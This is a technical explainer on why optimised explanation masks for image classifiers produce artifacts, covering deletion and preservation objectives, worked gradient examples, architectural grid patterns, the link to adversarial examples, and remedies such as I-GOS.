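# Unnatural artifacts in optimised explanation masks: causes, remedies and tests

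## How an explanation mask is computed

An explanation mask is a map of an image that marks the parts an image classifier relies on for one of its outputs. Researchers compute these masks to find out whether a classifier recognises a truck, for example, by the truck itself or by something that often appears next to trucks. An optimisation algorithm searches for the mask by gradually deleting or keeping pixels and tracking how the classifier's output changes. Without further constraints, the search often produces artifacts, which are patterns that change the output but were not in the original image. Their causes and remedies depend on the details of the search.

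Fong and Vedaldi (2017) introduced this kind of search in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*. In one example, they computed a mask for the class "chocolate sauce" on a photograph with a spoon and a jar full of sauce, and the mask marked the spoon. They checked this by blurring each object by hand, and blurring the spoon lowered the classifier's output more than blurring the jar. They guessed that the training photographs for this class contain more spoons than jars, and some of the photographs they looked at seemed to confirm this.

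### The classifier and its class score

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in the colour values of an image and returns one number for each class in a fixed list. The network that Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, examined had learnt from 1.2 million labelled images and returned 1,000 such numbers, one for each class of the ImageNet challenge. The number for a class is its class score, and it comes in two forms. The raw score S(c), or logit, can be any real number. The softmax function turns the raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

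P(c) = exp S(c) / Σₖ exp S(k)

The difference matters for any search that tries to raise a score. If a classifier has two classes with raw scores of 2 and 1, the first class has a probability of 0.73. Lowering the second score to 0 raises that probability to 0.88, though the first class's raw score is still 2. A search on the probability can therefore succeed by suppressing rival classes, which is why Simonyan and colleagues used the raw score when they generated images to represent a class. Among mask methods, Fong and Vedaldi minimised the probability, while *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) maximised the raw score.

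The simplest way to find the important parts of an image is to slide a grey square across it and record how far the class score falls at each position. This method tests one region of fixed shape at a time, so it can miss regions that matter only in combination, whereas an explanation mask is optimised over all the pixels at once.

### The mask and the fill

The mask m gives each pixel a value from 0 (removed) to 1 (kept). If x is the original image and r is the fill, meaning whatever replaces the removed pixels, the masked image is

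e = m·x + (1 − m)·r

with the multiplication done pixel by pixel. Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, write it in this form. A pixel with brightness 0.9, a fill of 0.5 and a mask value of 0.25 comes out at 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.6.

The fill is needed because a classifier has no input that means "nothing here". It computes its output from a grid of fixed size, and every position must hold a number. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) points out that most models need all of their inputs to make a prediction, so an input can't simply be withheld. Setting a pixel to zero still gives it a colour, which in the networks that Wagner and colleagues studied is the grey of the average training image. Ideally, the fill would show what the photograph would have looked like without the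 object, but nobody has access to the process that produced the photograph.

Fong and Vedaldi used three stand-ins for deletion:

- Constant: the fill is a single average colour μ, so e = m·x + (1 − m)·μ.
- Noise: the fill is a separate random draw η from a Gaussian distribution for each pixel, so e = m·x + (1 − m)·η.
- Blur: each pixel becomes a weighted average of its neighbourhood, and the neighbourhood widens as the mask value falls. The width is σ₀·(1 − m), with σ₀ = 10 for a fully removed pixel, enough to blur the image heavily.

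(The 2017 paper prints the blur width as σ₀·m, which would blur the kept pixels most and contradicts its own convention. Fong and colleagues have 1 − m in the 2019 version.)

Blur in this form doesn't quite fit the formula for e, because a mask value of one half produces a narrower blur rather than an even mixture of two images. Qi, Khorram and Li (2019), in *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients*, make it fit by blurring the whole image once and using the blurred copy as r. The choice of fill affects the result, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, include it among the assumptions a study should report with its maps.

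### Deletion and preservation

A masked image only becomes an explanation once there is a rule for preferring one mask to another. Fong and Vedaldi proposed two such rules and called them games. The deletion game is the search for the smallest region whose removal makes the class score collapse. With f for the class score and i running over the pixels, the mask is the one that minimises

f(e) + λ·Σᵢ(1 − mᵢ)

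The preservation game is the search for the smallest region that keeps the class score high when everything else is gone. Here the mask minimises

−f(e) + λ·Σᵢ mᵢ

Both sums are size penalties. Without them, the trivial solution would be to delete the whole image in the deletion game and to keep all of it in the preservation game. The weight λ sets the penalty per pixel. If f is a probability and λ is 0.001, deleting 100 pixels adds a penalty of 0.1, so the deletion improves the objective only if the probability falls by more than that. λ has no natural value, since it trades pixels against score. Fong and colleagues criticised the 2017 formulation for this reason and fixed the area of the mask in advance instead. Neither objective, as written here, includes a term for the shape of the mask. The smoothness penalties that most methods add were introduced to remedy artifacts.

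The two games can give different answers for the same image. In a photograph of two dogs, preserving one dog may be enough to keep the score for "dog" high, while deletion has to damage both to lower it. Even so, Wagner and colleagues found that deletion generally changes fewer pixels, because spoiling the evidence for a class takes less change than maintaining it.

Later methods still use the preservation game, the deletion game or both. Fong and colleagues also describe a hybrid, which maximises the score of the kept region minus the score of the rest. *Extremal Contours* (2025) restricts the mask to one smooth closed outline and compares a preserved and a deleted variant of the image over a blurred background. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) uses preservation, but minimises the squared difference between the outputs for the masked image and the original.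 This objective does not reward a masked image for scoring higher than the original, whereas plain maximisation does. Fong and colleagues show an image for which a mask that keeps about 15% of the area scores higher than the whole image.

### Why the mask is not simply yes or no

The natural choice is a binary mask, which marks each pixel as either kept or removed, and Fong and colleagues start their derivation from one. But an image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size, has 50,176 pixels and therefore 2⁵⁰¹⁷⁶ possible binary masks, which is too many to try. The usual shortcut, gradient descent, doesn't work on a binary mask either, because it relies on how the score responds to a very small change in each mask value, and a binary value can only jump between 0 and 1.

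Letting the mask take any value between 0 and 1 solves both problems, but the search can then pass through or stop at half-transparent images that no binary mask could produce. Most methods are therefore designed to end with values near 0 or 1. Trędowicz and colleagues rescale the mask values so that their mean equals a budget, then cap them at 1. Because of the rescaling, raising one pixel's value lowers the others, and the final masks are nearly binary, with a narrow band of intermediate values at the edges.

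### One gradient step, and then many

Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train neural networks, also gives the input gradient: for each pixel, the rate at which the class score changes as that pixel gets brighter. The masked image can be rewritten as e = r + m·(x − r). Raising a mask value by a small amount δ therefore brightens the pixel by δ·(x − r), and the chain rule gives

∂f/∂mᵢ = (∂f/∂eᵢ)·(xᵢ − rᵢ)

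The gradient for a mask value is the input gradient times the difference between the image and the fill. If a colour pixel has a single mask value, the gradient is the sum of these products over the three colour channels. The input gradient is taken at the current masked image e, not at the original image.

A toy classifier with four grey pixels shows the rule at work. Let its class score be

f = 4·e₁·e₂ + 3·e₃ − 2·e₄

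so that the first two pixels count jointly. The image is x = (0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.1) and the fill is a uniform 0.5, which makes x − r = (0.4, 0.3, 0, −0.4). The search is a deletion game with λ = 0.9, and it starts with every pixel kept.

At the start the score is 4.18 and the input gradient is (3.2, 3.6, 3, −2). Multiplying by x − r gives the mask gradient (1.28, 1.08, 0, 0.8). Pixel 3's entry is 0 despite its large input gradient, because the pixel already has the colour of the fill and deleting it changes nothing. Pixel 4's entry is positive despite its negative input gradient, because the pixel is darker than the fill, so deleting it would brighten it and lower the score. The size penalty subtracts 0.9 from each entry, which leaves (0.38, 0.18, −0.9, −0.1). Pixel 4's entry is now negative because the penalty is larger than the 0.8 it gained from lowering the score. Gradient descent subtracts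 these values from the mask, so a step size of 1 gives (0.62, 0.82, 1.9, 1.1), and clipping to the permitted range returns the last two values to 1.

Repeating the step gives this sequence:

| Steps taken | m₁ | m₂ | m₃ | m₄ | Class score | Score plus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.18 | 4.18 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 1 | 1 | 3.53 | 4.04 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.82 | 1 | 1 | 3.18 | 3.95 |
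| 3 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 1 | 1 | 2.92 | 3.82 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.90 | 3.80 |

Pixel 2 starts to disappear and then comes back because its effect on the score depends on pixel 1. Once pixel 1 is mostly gone, deleting pixel 2 as well no longer has a net benefit.

A one-step saliency map misses this. Simonyan and colleagues compute theirs with a single backpropagation pass on the original image, using the size of the input gradient at each pixel. For the toy image the map would be (3.2, 3.6, 3, 2), with pixel 2 highest and pixel 3 not far below it. These values are correct, but they describe infinitesimal changes to the image, and Qi and colleagues object that such changes need not resemble the ones large enough to alter a decision. Fong and Vedaldi add that a linear classifier has the same gradient for every image, so the gradient can't show what matters in a particular one. Their method uses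 the same kind of gradient but recomputes it after every change to the mask, so it captures how the network responds as evidence is removed.

Repetition doesn't guarantee the best mask. If the toy search starts with pixel 2 deleted and the others kept, it never moves, because every small change makes the objective worse. It stays at 4.00, although another mask would give 3.80. Qi and colleagues report the same problem in real networks. To address it, they replace the gradient of the score with an average of gradients taken at points between the current mask and a fully deleted image, which gives the search some information about masks further from the current one. Their method usually needs only 10 to 20 steps, but they still saw it stop at local optima in some cases.

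Other methods take many more steps. Fong and Vedaldi ran 300 steps, starting from the smallest central disc that suppressed the score by 99%. Fong and colleagues ran 1,600, starting from a mask of all ones, and Trędowicz and colleagues ran 2,000.

Much the same calculation produces adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly, by optimisation, so that a network misclassifies them. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed how GoogLeNet, an image classifier, classified a photograph by shifting each input value by 0.007, too little for a person to notice. They used the input gradient to choose the direction of each shift, so the many tiny effects added up to a large change in the output. Defences exist, but NIST (2025), the US standards agency, says the problem still needs more research. An attacker can change each pixel freely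 within a small limit, whereas a mask can only move a pixel towards the fill but can move it all the way.

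## What the artifacts look like

Artifacts range from changes too faint to notice to a whole object sketched into the picture. Four published examples cover most of this range and differ in the fill, the game and the effect on the class score.

### Swirls on a cup and marks in the sky

Two of the examples are photographs from Fong and Vedaldi, one of a cup and one of a pole against the sky. GoogLeNet classified both correctly with high confidence, but failed on both after masking. They found the masks with a variant of the deletion game that lowered the combined probability of the network's top five classes instead of that of a single class.

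On the first photograph, the search produced highly structured swirls along the rim of the cup, though it could have blotted out the cup instead. On the second, it left the pole visible and put sharp, unnatural marks in the sky. Anyone who took that mask as an explanation would conclude that GoogLeNet had relied on the sky and not on the pole.

These are the settings for the two masks, next to the ones Fong and Vedaldi normally used:

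| Setting | Cup | Sky | Usual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill | constant, noise and blur together | constant | blur |
| Classes lowered | top five | top five | target class |
| Learning rate | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Size penalty λ₁ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Smoothness penalty λ₂ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻² | 10⁻² |
| Exponent β | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The smoothness penalty, called total variation (TV), adds up the differences between neighbouring mask values, each raised to the power β, and multiplies the sum by a weight, λ₂. This penalty alone did not prevent the artifacts, even though λ₂ was above zero for both masks and at its usual value for the sky mask.

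The sizes of the penalties suggest why. With the sky settings, a jump from 0 to 1 between two neighbouring mask values adds a penalty of 0.01. Pushing the total of the top five probabilities from near 1 to near 0 improves the objective by almost 1, enough to outweigh up to about 100 such jumps. With the cup settings, a full jump adds only 0.001, and a difference of 0.1 adds only one millionth.

Fong and Vedaldi normally used two further safeguards. They optimised a coarse mask of 28 × 28 values and enlarged it, and they applied jitter, randomly shifting the image by up to three pixels. They do not state in the captions whether they used either safeguard for these two masks. Their list of default settings suggests that they used both, but they also present the pictures as typical of the plain deletion objective, which has neither. The marks in the sky are so sharp that the coarse mask was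 probably off, because enlarging 28 × 28 values eightfold and blurring the result would smooth out most sharp lines. The pictures therefore show that a smoothness penalty of this strength can fail, but not that all three safeguards can fail together.

Fong and Vedaldi were also concerned that a shape as simple as a hard-edged disc might trigger an artifact, so they blurred the rim of the disc from which each search starts (*Supplementary Materials for "Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation"*).

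### A faint pattern on a cat and a barn drawn in noise

Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, took a photograph that a classifier recognised with high confidence as a "tabby cat" and multiplied it pixel by pixel by a mask, which amounts to using zero as the fill value. A person would hardly notice the change, but the classifier no longer recognised a tabby cat.

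They don't give the mask values, but values just below 1 are enough for a change of this kind. For example, a mask value of 0.99 changes a pixel's brightness from 0.8 to 0.792. The size penalty does little to prevent such masks. Lowering all 50,176 mask values of a 224 × 224 image to 0.99 adds the same penalty as deleting about 502 pixels outright, which is 0.05 at Fong and Vedaldi's usual λ₁. The mask is useless as an explanation because it doesn't single out any part of the cat.

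In *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*, Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022) ran a preservation game on a photograph that a classifier had correctly labelled "barn". They penalised the mask's size but did nothing to keep it smooth. The fill was random noise with the same average as the photograph's pixel values and a similar spread, and they averaged the class probability over 16 draws. After 300 steps, the mask contained an artificial barn, with lines that are not in the photograph.

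A mask can create lines that aren't in the photograph, because the border between kept and removed pixels is visible. For example, if a mask keeps a thin row of sky pixels with a brightness of 0.8 and replaces the pixels on either side with noise that averages 0.5, the row shows up as a bright stroke, even though the sky in the photograph was uniform. Averaging over several noise samples doesn't remove the stroke, because it stays in the same place while the noise changes.

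### Faint patterns, visible marks and drawn-in features

The examples fall into three groups:

- Faint patterns destroy a class score without visibly changing the photograph, as with the tabby cat.
- Visible marks destroy a class score and leave something a person can see, as with the cup and the sky.
- Drawn-in features create the evidence for a class score, as with the barn.

One would expect the deletion game to produce faint patterns and visible marks, because most of the photograph stays in place and the mask only has to disrupt the evidence for the class. Wagner and colleagues suggest, for example, that suppressing a small part of an image may be enough to change the predicted breed of a dog.

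Drawn-in features arise in the preservation game, where most of the photograph is removed and the support for the class has to come from the few remaining pixels and their arrangement. Trędowicz and colleagues write that artifacts often occur when large regions disappear completely, which is one reason their 2026 method fills these regions partly with a blurred copy of the image.

The risk of artifacts seems greatest when the photograph contains little evidence for the class. Fong and Vedaldi compared masks from both games by eye, without counting artifacts, and judged the deletion masks to be better. Their explanation is that a photograph always contains some evidence that a mask can delete, but if the class score is already low, a mask may be unable to raise it without introducing artifacts.

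The match between groups and games is not strict. Faint patterns can also create a score, as when Wagner and colleagues turned off their method's safeguard and obtained a "limousine" from a photograph of a lizard. When a search works on probabilities, lowering one score also raises others. If the top five classes for the cup photograph fell from a total probability of 0.95 to 0.05, the lost 0.90 must have gone to other classes. The swirls might therefore work by resembling another object as well as by hiding the cup.

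### Two working definitions

Fong and Vedaldi describe artifacts as a subset of the images that have a "negligible probability when the network is operated normally", and add that not all artifacts look unnatural. This definition covers all four examples, including the tabby cat. In *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) similarly argue that unconstrained input optimisation inevitably leads to inputs unlike those the network was trained on, where its behaviour is unpredictable.

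Rarity is hard to measure, though, and it is too broad a criterion. A photograph with a grey or blurred hole is also very rare among a classifier's normal inputs, even if the hole exactly covers the object. Kolek and colleagues accept that their method's masked images lie outside the normal range, but still consider them meaningful.

They define artifacts as artificial edges instead, meaning edges in the masked image that the original lacks. This gives them a number, the hallucination score:

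hallucination score = (edge pixels in the masked image that are not edge pixels in the original) / (edge pixels in the original)

If a photograph has 4,000 edge pixels and the masked image has 3,000, of which 1,000 are new, the score is 1,000 / 4,000 = 0.25. Kolek and colleagues report that artificial edges are barely visible at scores around 0.01. When they computed masks without smoothness constraints for 500 random ImageNet photographs, the scores were extremely high, so the barn image was not an exception.

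The edge count would probably miss a pattern as faint as the one on the tabby cat. It could also penalise an accurate mask, because a hard-edged cut-out of a real barn adds new edges wherever the cut runs through plain sky or grass.

Another example from Dabkowski and Gal shows why a strange appearance is not enough to meet either definition. Using Fong and Vedaldi's optimisation, they reduced a photograph of seals to a small region containing parts of one seal's face and its whiskers. A person would struggle to recognise the animal, but the classifier was more than 90% confident that it was a seal. The result is strange, and certainly rare as an input, but the whiskers were in the photograph. The masks in the cup, sky, cat and barn examples, by contrast, created patterns that were not in the photographs.

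### Grid patterns from the network's architecture

Some regular patterns in explanations have a different origin. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, noticed grid-like textures in gradient maps of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. The textures appeared in ResNet-50 with both trained and random weights, but not in the older VGG-16. They suspected that the textures came from ResNet's skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the next few layers, but left the question open.

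Wagner and colleagues then found an even finer grid in optimised masks for ResNet50, and a weaker one outside the object. The grid appeared even with their method's safeguard against features absent from the original image turned on, which suggests that it is a different kind of artifact from the barn.

Later work points to downsampling, the steps at which a network reduces the resolution of its internal maps. One way to downsample is a convolution with stride 2, which moves a small grid of weights across its input two pixels at a time. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Smooth Deep Saliency*, give a minimal example. The input is a 16 × 16 image in which every pixel is 1, and the weights are

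| | |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 |

Because the weights move by their own width, each pixel is multiplied by exactly one of them. If the output is the sum of all the results, the gradient for a pixel is that weight. One pixel in four therefore has a gradient of −1 and the others have 1, in a pattern that repeats every two pixels. The pattern is the same for any image, since the gradient of a weighted sum doesn't depend on the pixel values.

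*Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) describes a more extreme case in ResNet50, where some convolutions have a 1×1 kernel and a stride of 2. Such a layer reads only a quarter of its input positions, on a fixed grid, so the other three quarters receive no gradient from it. In the standard ResNet design, some of these layers are on the skip connections, so Nie and colleagues' guess may have been partly right.

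Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, emphasise max-pooling more, another form of downsampling. Max-pooling passes on only the largest value in each small window, so only the position that held this value receives a gradient. They measured the fine-grained variation in ResNet50's gradients at each layer and found a jump at each max-pooling step. An untrained ResNet50 showed a similar trend. When they replaced max-pooling with average-pooling, which spreads the gradient over the whole window, the variation fell clearly below the original network's. This is the strongest evidence for an architectural cause because it shows the effect of changing the suspected component.

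A comparison of architectures in *HyenaPixel* (2024) fits this account. The paper applies the method of Wagner and colleagues to several networks and again finds a checkerboard pattern. Masks for transformers, which are built around attention instead of convolution, were smoother and denser than those for classical convolutional networks.

The grids come from a network's architecture and can appear before any training, while the swirls and the barn come from optimising a mask for one objective on one photograph. Both kinds of artifact can appear in an optimised mask, because a grid in the input gradient carries over to the mask's gradient, and deleting pixels along it can leave a checkerboard that wasn't in the photograph. The grid may still be informative, since Herdt and colleagues suggest that convolutional downsampling makes some pixels count more than others. If they are right, a mask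 that favours those pixels is correct about the network, even if it looks unnatural.

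## Why gradient descent finds patterns that fool the network

The search for a deletion mask is almost the same problem as the search for an adversarial example. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a retrospective by the team that developed I-GOS, the integrated-gradient method of Qi and colleagues, puts the two objectives next to each other. An attack looks for a change Δ to the image that minimises

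f(x + Δ) + ‖Δ‖²

where f is the class score and the second term keeps the change small. (The paper prints a minus sign before the second term, which would reward large changes.) The masked image m·x + (1 − m)·r equals x + (1 − m)·(r − x), so the deletion game minimises

f(x + (1 − m)·(r − x)) + λ·Σᵢ(1 − mᵢ)

A deletion mask is therefore an attack in which Δ must have the form (1 − m)·(r − x).

Mask searches and adversarial attacks also follow the same basic procedure. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) describes projected gradient descent, a standard attack that repeatedly takes a small step along the gradient, then returns any pixel that has passed the permitted limit to that limit. A mask search does the same, except that it clips the mask values to the range from 0 to 1.

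Because Δ has this form, a mask can only move pixels towards the fill, which limits the patterns it can produce. But a mask can move pixels much further than the attacks that Salvatore and colleagues consider, which stay within 8/255, or about 0.03. With a fill of 0.5, a mask can change a pixel with a brightness of 0.9 by up to 0.4.

### Many small changes in a linear model

A linear model shows why such a restricted attack still works. Its class score is f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ·xᵢ + b, with one weight per pixel. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that an attacker who shifts every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by ε times the number of pixels times the average size of a weight. With ε fixed, the effect grows with every added pixel.

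For a mask, the score falls by

f(x) − f(e) = Σᵢ (1 − mᵢ)·wᵢ·(xᵢ − rᵢ)

The product wᵢ·(xᵢ − rᵢ) is the pixel's contribution, meaning the amount by which the score falls if the mask removes the pixel completely. An attacker can use every pixel by choosing the direction of the shift, whereas a mask can use only pixels with a positive contribution, which support the class. If the signs are random, these pixels still make up about half the image.

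Suppose that half of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 × 224 image support the class and half oppose it, each with a contribution of size 0.01. If the mask lowers its value at each supporting pixel from 1 to 0.99, the score falls by 25,088 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 2.5. With λ = 10⁻⁴, the size penalty is 25,088 × 0.01 × 10⁻⁴, or about 0.025. A pixel that differs from the fill by 0.4 changes by 0.004, roughly one brightness step in an 8-bit image.

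Now suppose that the object fills a tenth of the image, and that 2,634 of its 5,018 pixels support the class while 2,384 oppose it. Deleting the object also lowers the score by 2.5, because most of the contributions cancel out. But the penalty is now about 0.50, twenty times as much.

| Mask | Pixels changed | New mask value | Fall in score | Size penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint pattern on the supporting pixels | 25,088 | 0.99 | 2.5 | 0.025 |
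| Scattered supporting pixels deleted | 251 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.025 |
| Whole object deleted | 5,018 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.50 |
| Faint pattern on a random half of the pixels | 25,088 | 0.99 | about 0 | 0.025 |

The difference is large enough to change the outcome of the search. If the class has a probability of 0.90 and the other raw scores stay the same, lowering its raw score by 2.5 reduces the probability to 0.42. This improves the objective by 0.48, which easily outweighs the penalty for the faint pattern. The penalty for deleting the object, however, is slightly larger than the resulting improvement.

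The faint pattern has a low deletion penalty because it selects the right pixels, not because it is faint. Deleting 251 scattered supporting pixels incurs exactly the same penalty. A smoothness penalty distinguishes the two, but with Fong and Vedaldi's usual settings it penalises the wrong one more. The scattered holes would add about 10, because the mask value jumps fully on all four sides of each hole. The faint pattern would add only about 0.001, because cubing a difference of 0.01 makes it negligible.

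### One optimised mask or an average of many

The last row of the table shows why random masks rarely cause this problem. A random half of the pixels contains about as many opposing as supporting ones, so their effects cancel and the score typically rises or falls by only about 0.01. Goodfellow and colleagues make the same point about random noise, whose expected product with any fixed set of weights is zero.

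RISE, a method that needs no gradients, relies on random masks. In the formula that Sarpong and Commey give, the importance of pixel i is

(1/N)·Σₙ f(e⁽ⁿ⁾)·mᵢ⁽ⁿ⁾ / p

where N is the number of masks, e⁽ⁿ⁾ is the image under the n-th mask and p is the probability that a mask keeps the pixel. A pixel ranks highly if the class score tends to be high whenever the pixel is visible. Out of 4,000 masks, one freak mask that happens to fool the network barely shifts this average. An optimiser does the opposite, because it looks for the most extreme mask it can reach and reports only that one. Fong and Vedaldi acknowledged this risk in "committing to finding a single representative perturbation".

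Qi and colleagues compared the two approaches on 5,000 ImageNet photographs with the classifier VGG19, using two scores based on a ranking of pixels by importance. The deletion score is the average class probability as the highest-ranked pixels are removed step by step, so lower is better. The insertion score is the average class probability as the same pixels are added step by step to a blurred image, so higher is better. At full resolution, Fong and Vedaldi's method had a better deletion score than RISE (0.048 against 0.108) but a worse insertion score (0.416 against 0.514). One would expect this if some of the optimised masks were artifacts. Removing a few scattered pixels can disrupt the evidence for a class enough to give a good deletion score, but adding those pixels to a blurred image doesn't let the network recognise the object.

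The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of averaging, since Qi and colleagues built the RISE masks from grids of only 7 × 7 values, and coarse masks are less prone to artifacts even without averaging. RISE also took about 62 seconds per image on another classifier, ResNet50, compared with 17 for the optimised mask.

A single mask can mislead even without an artifact. The I-GOS team searched a 7 × 7 grid for small regions that preserve at least 90% of the classifier's confidence. About 30% of 5,000 ImageNet photographs had more than one such region, even when the regions could share at most one of the 49 patches. An optimiser that returns one of these regions does not reveal the others.

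### Conditions that let artifacts form

The large drop in score in the linear example depends heavily on having one free mask value per pixel. Suppose the mask has only 28 × 28 values, each covering a block of 8 × 8 pixels. If supporting and opposing pixels are scattered at random, they largely cancel within each block. Lowering the mask by 0.01 in the more supportive half of the blocks then reduces the score by about 0.25 instead of 2.5. The I-GOS team found the same tendency in real networks, where adversarial masks were a more severe problem at higher resolutions. *Extremal Contours* also attributes adversarial solutions to free parameters, and describes its mask's outline with 2K + 3 numbers, where K sets how much detail the outline can have. With K = 10, the mask needs 23 numbers instead of 50,176.

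The search also fits its mask to a single image. Dabkowski and Gal argue that such a mask greatly overfits, and that only a large smoothness penalty keeps artifacts from forming. They instead trained a separate network on 250,000 images to produce masks. Because this network uses the same weights for every image, it can't easily store a pattern that suits the exact pixel values of one photograph. They concede that the network could in theory still learn adversarial masks. This is a real possibility, because attackers can construct universal perturbations, which are single patterns that fool a network on many images. According to *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026), these patterns suggest that the decision boundaries around different images share directions.

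Continuous mask values, which gradient descent needs, also make the faint pattern possible. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, optimised a series of nested masks of different sizes to raise the insertion score directly, and found that continuous masks worked better for this than binary ones. Binary masks would mainly make artifacts harder for the optimiser to find, but wouldn't rule them out, as the 251 scattered pixels show.

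Finally, ordinary training doesn't teach a network to respond sensibly to masked images, because it includes none. Results on adversarial examples suggest that the right training would help. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits together with versions altered to fool it, and its error rate on altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with two kinds of random noise of the same size had almost no effect, with error rates of 86% and 90%. By analogy, a network trained on randomly masked photographs might still be vulnerable to optimised masks.

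### What theories of adversarial examples predict about masks

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to local linearity. They argued that designers choose network components that behave almost linearly because these are easier to train, so the linear calculation carries over to deep networks. As evidence, they showed that a single step of size 0.1 along the sign of the gradient made a convolutional network misclassify 87% of its test images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs.

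If this explanation is right, artifacts should get stronger as the number of free mask values grows, and one gradient step from the original image should often produce one. They should also look like faint noise, since the signs of the weights can change from pixel to pixel. The tabby cat fits this description, but the barn doesn't, because its lines have a recognisable structure and the mask produced them by removing most of the photograph.

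Later work has found problems with the linear account even for ordinary attacks. A network with piecewise linear components divides the space of images into regions and is exactly linear within each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its adversarial version did not lie in the same region, and that the path between them crossed more boundaries than a path in a random direction. This rules out the strict version of the account, though a function with many slight bends can still be nearly linear. Salvatore and colleagues add that linearity doesn't explain why attacks with many steps work better than attacks with one.

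Another common explanation is that adversarial examples lie far from the training data, where nothing has constrained the network's behaviour. Brinner and Zarrieß favour this explanation, as does the I-GOS team. If it is right, random masks can also cause errors, though less reliably than optimised ones, and artifacts should become rarer as masked images look more like photographs. It also fits the barn example, because a few strokes on a background of noise look like nothing in the training set. But Salvatore and colleagues cite earlier work that found adversarial examples among natural-looking images too, so artifacts may occur even when the masked image looks realistic.

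For masks, the two accounts seem to complement each other. Distance from the training data explains why training didn't correct the network's errors, but not why a search finds them so easily. An easy search also depends on the gradient remaining a useful guide over the length of a step, which is a much weaker requirement than linearity all the way to the adversarial example.

Researchers had not settled the question by 2026. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* lists both accounts, along with the shape of decision boundaries and the use of subtle patterns that do help predict the class. Whether networks rely on such patterns in normal use affects how to interpret an artifact. Salvatore and colleagues state that there is no consensus and propose their own explanation.

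Salvatore and colleagues started from images of random noise and changed each one by gradient ascent until a classifier assigned it to a chosen class with high confidence. The resulting images still looked like noise. For a standard ResNet-50, they estimated that these images spread over more than 130,000 of the 150,528 dimensions of a colour image, while natural photographs of one class spread over about 20. They conclude that each class occupies so much of the space that any image is close to every class. Across 18 CIFAR-10 classifiers, those that resisted attacks better had classes with fewer dimensions.

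Salvatore and colleagues' procedure resembles a preservation game that starts from a noise fill, which suggests that such a game will often find a mask for a class the photograph doesn't show. There are two reasons for caution. A mask with one value per pixel can change an image in only 50,176 independent ways, a third as many as their search could. Their search also stopped as soon as it reached the required confidence, so some of the measured spread may come from the random starting images.

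In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured how far 100 CIFAR-10 photographs were from the decision boundary in different directions. For each photograph, they looked for the shortest change that altered the classification, then the shortest at right angles to it, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly across these directions, and also in random directions between them. This contradicts the older idea that adversarial examples are isolated points. A mask search therefore doesn't have to hit one exact pattern, and blocking one artifact may lead it to a neighbouring one. However, Paiton and colleagues chose their directions by attacking the network, so their result doesn't show how many of them a mask could follow.

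They also found that adversarial training moves the boundaries further away and makes them flatter. This seems to conflict with the idea that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, although a flat boundary is not the same thing as a linear class score.

### Local optima and the steps of I-GOS

A mask search can get stuck in a local optimum, so poor optimisation is a plausible cause of artifacts. Brinner and Zarrieß found that momentum, which keeps a search moving in its previous direction, was key to avoiding local optima. In *Extremal Contours*, starting closer to the object helped.

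I-GOS takes advantage of something unusual about the problem: the lowest class score is known in advance, because a completely deleted image scores close to zero. Only the penalties keep the search from going there. I-GOS therefore averages the score's gradient over masks on the way from the current mask m to full deletion,

(1/S)·Σₛ ∇f((s/S)·m), for s = 1 to S

where S is usually 20. It leaves the gradients of the size and smoothness penalties as they are.

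The four-pixel classifier from the first section shows how this can free the search that got stuck at 4.00 with only pixel 2 deleted. The entry for pixel 2 in the score's gradient is 1.08, more than the size penalty of 0.9, so the pixel stays deleted. But pixel 2 only matters this much while pixel 1 is visible. Averaged over 20 increasingly deleted versions of the mask, its entry is 0.85, less than the penalty, so the search starts to restore the pixel. With a fixed step size of 1, the objective first rises to about 4.09. Once pixel 2 is about 40% restored, pixel 1 begins to disappear, and after 21 steps the search arrives at the better mask with an objective of 3.80. (I-GOS itself adjusts the step size, and would take the uphill steps at the smallest size it allows.)

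I-GOS finds better solutions in real networks too. At a resolution of 28 × 28, Qi and colleagues measured a lower total objective for I-GOS (0.224) than for Fong and Vedaldi's method (0.335) under the same penalties. I-GOS also did better with two stronger sets of penalties.

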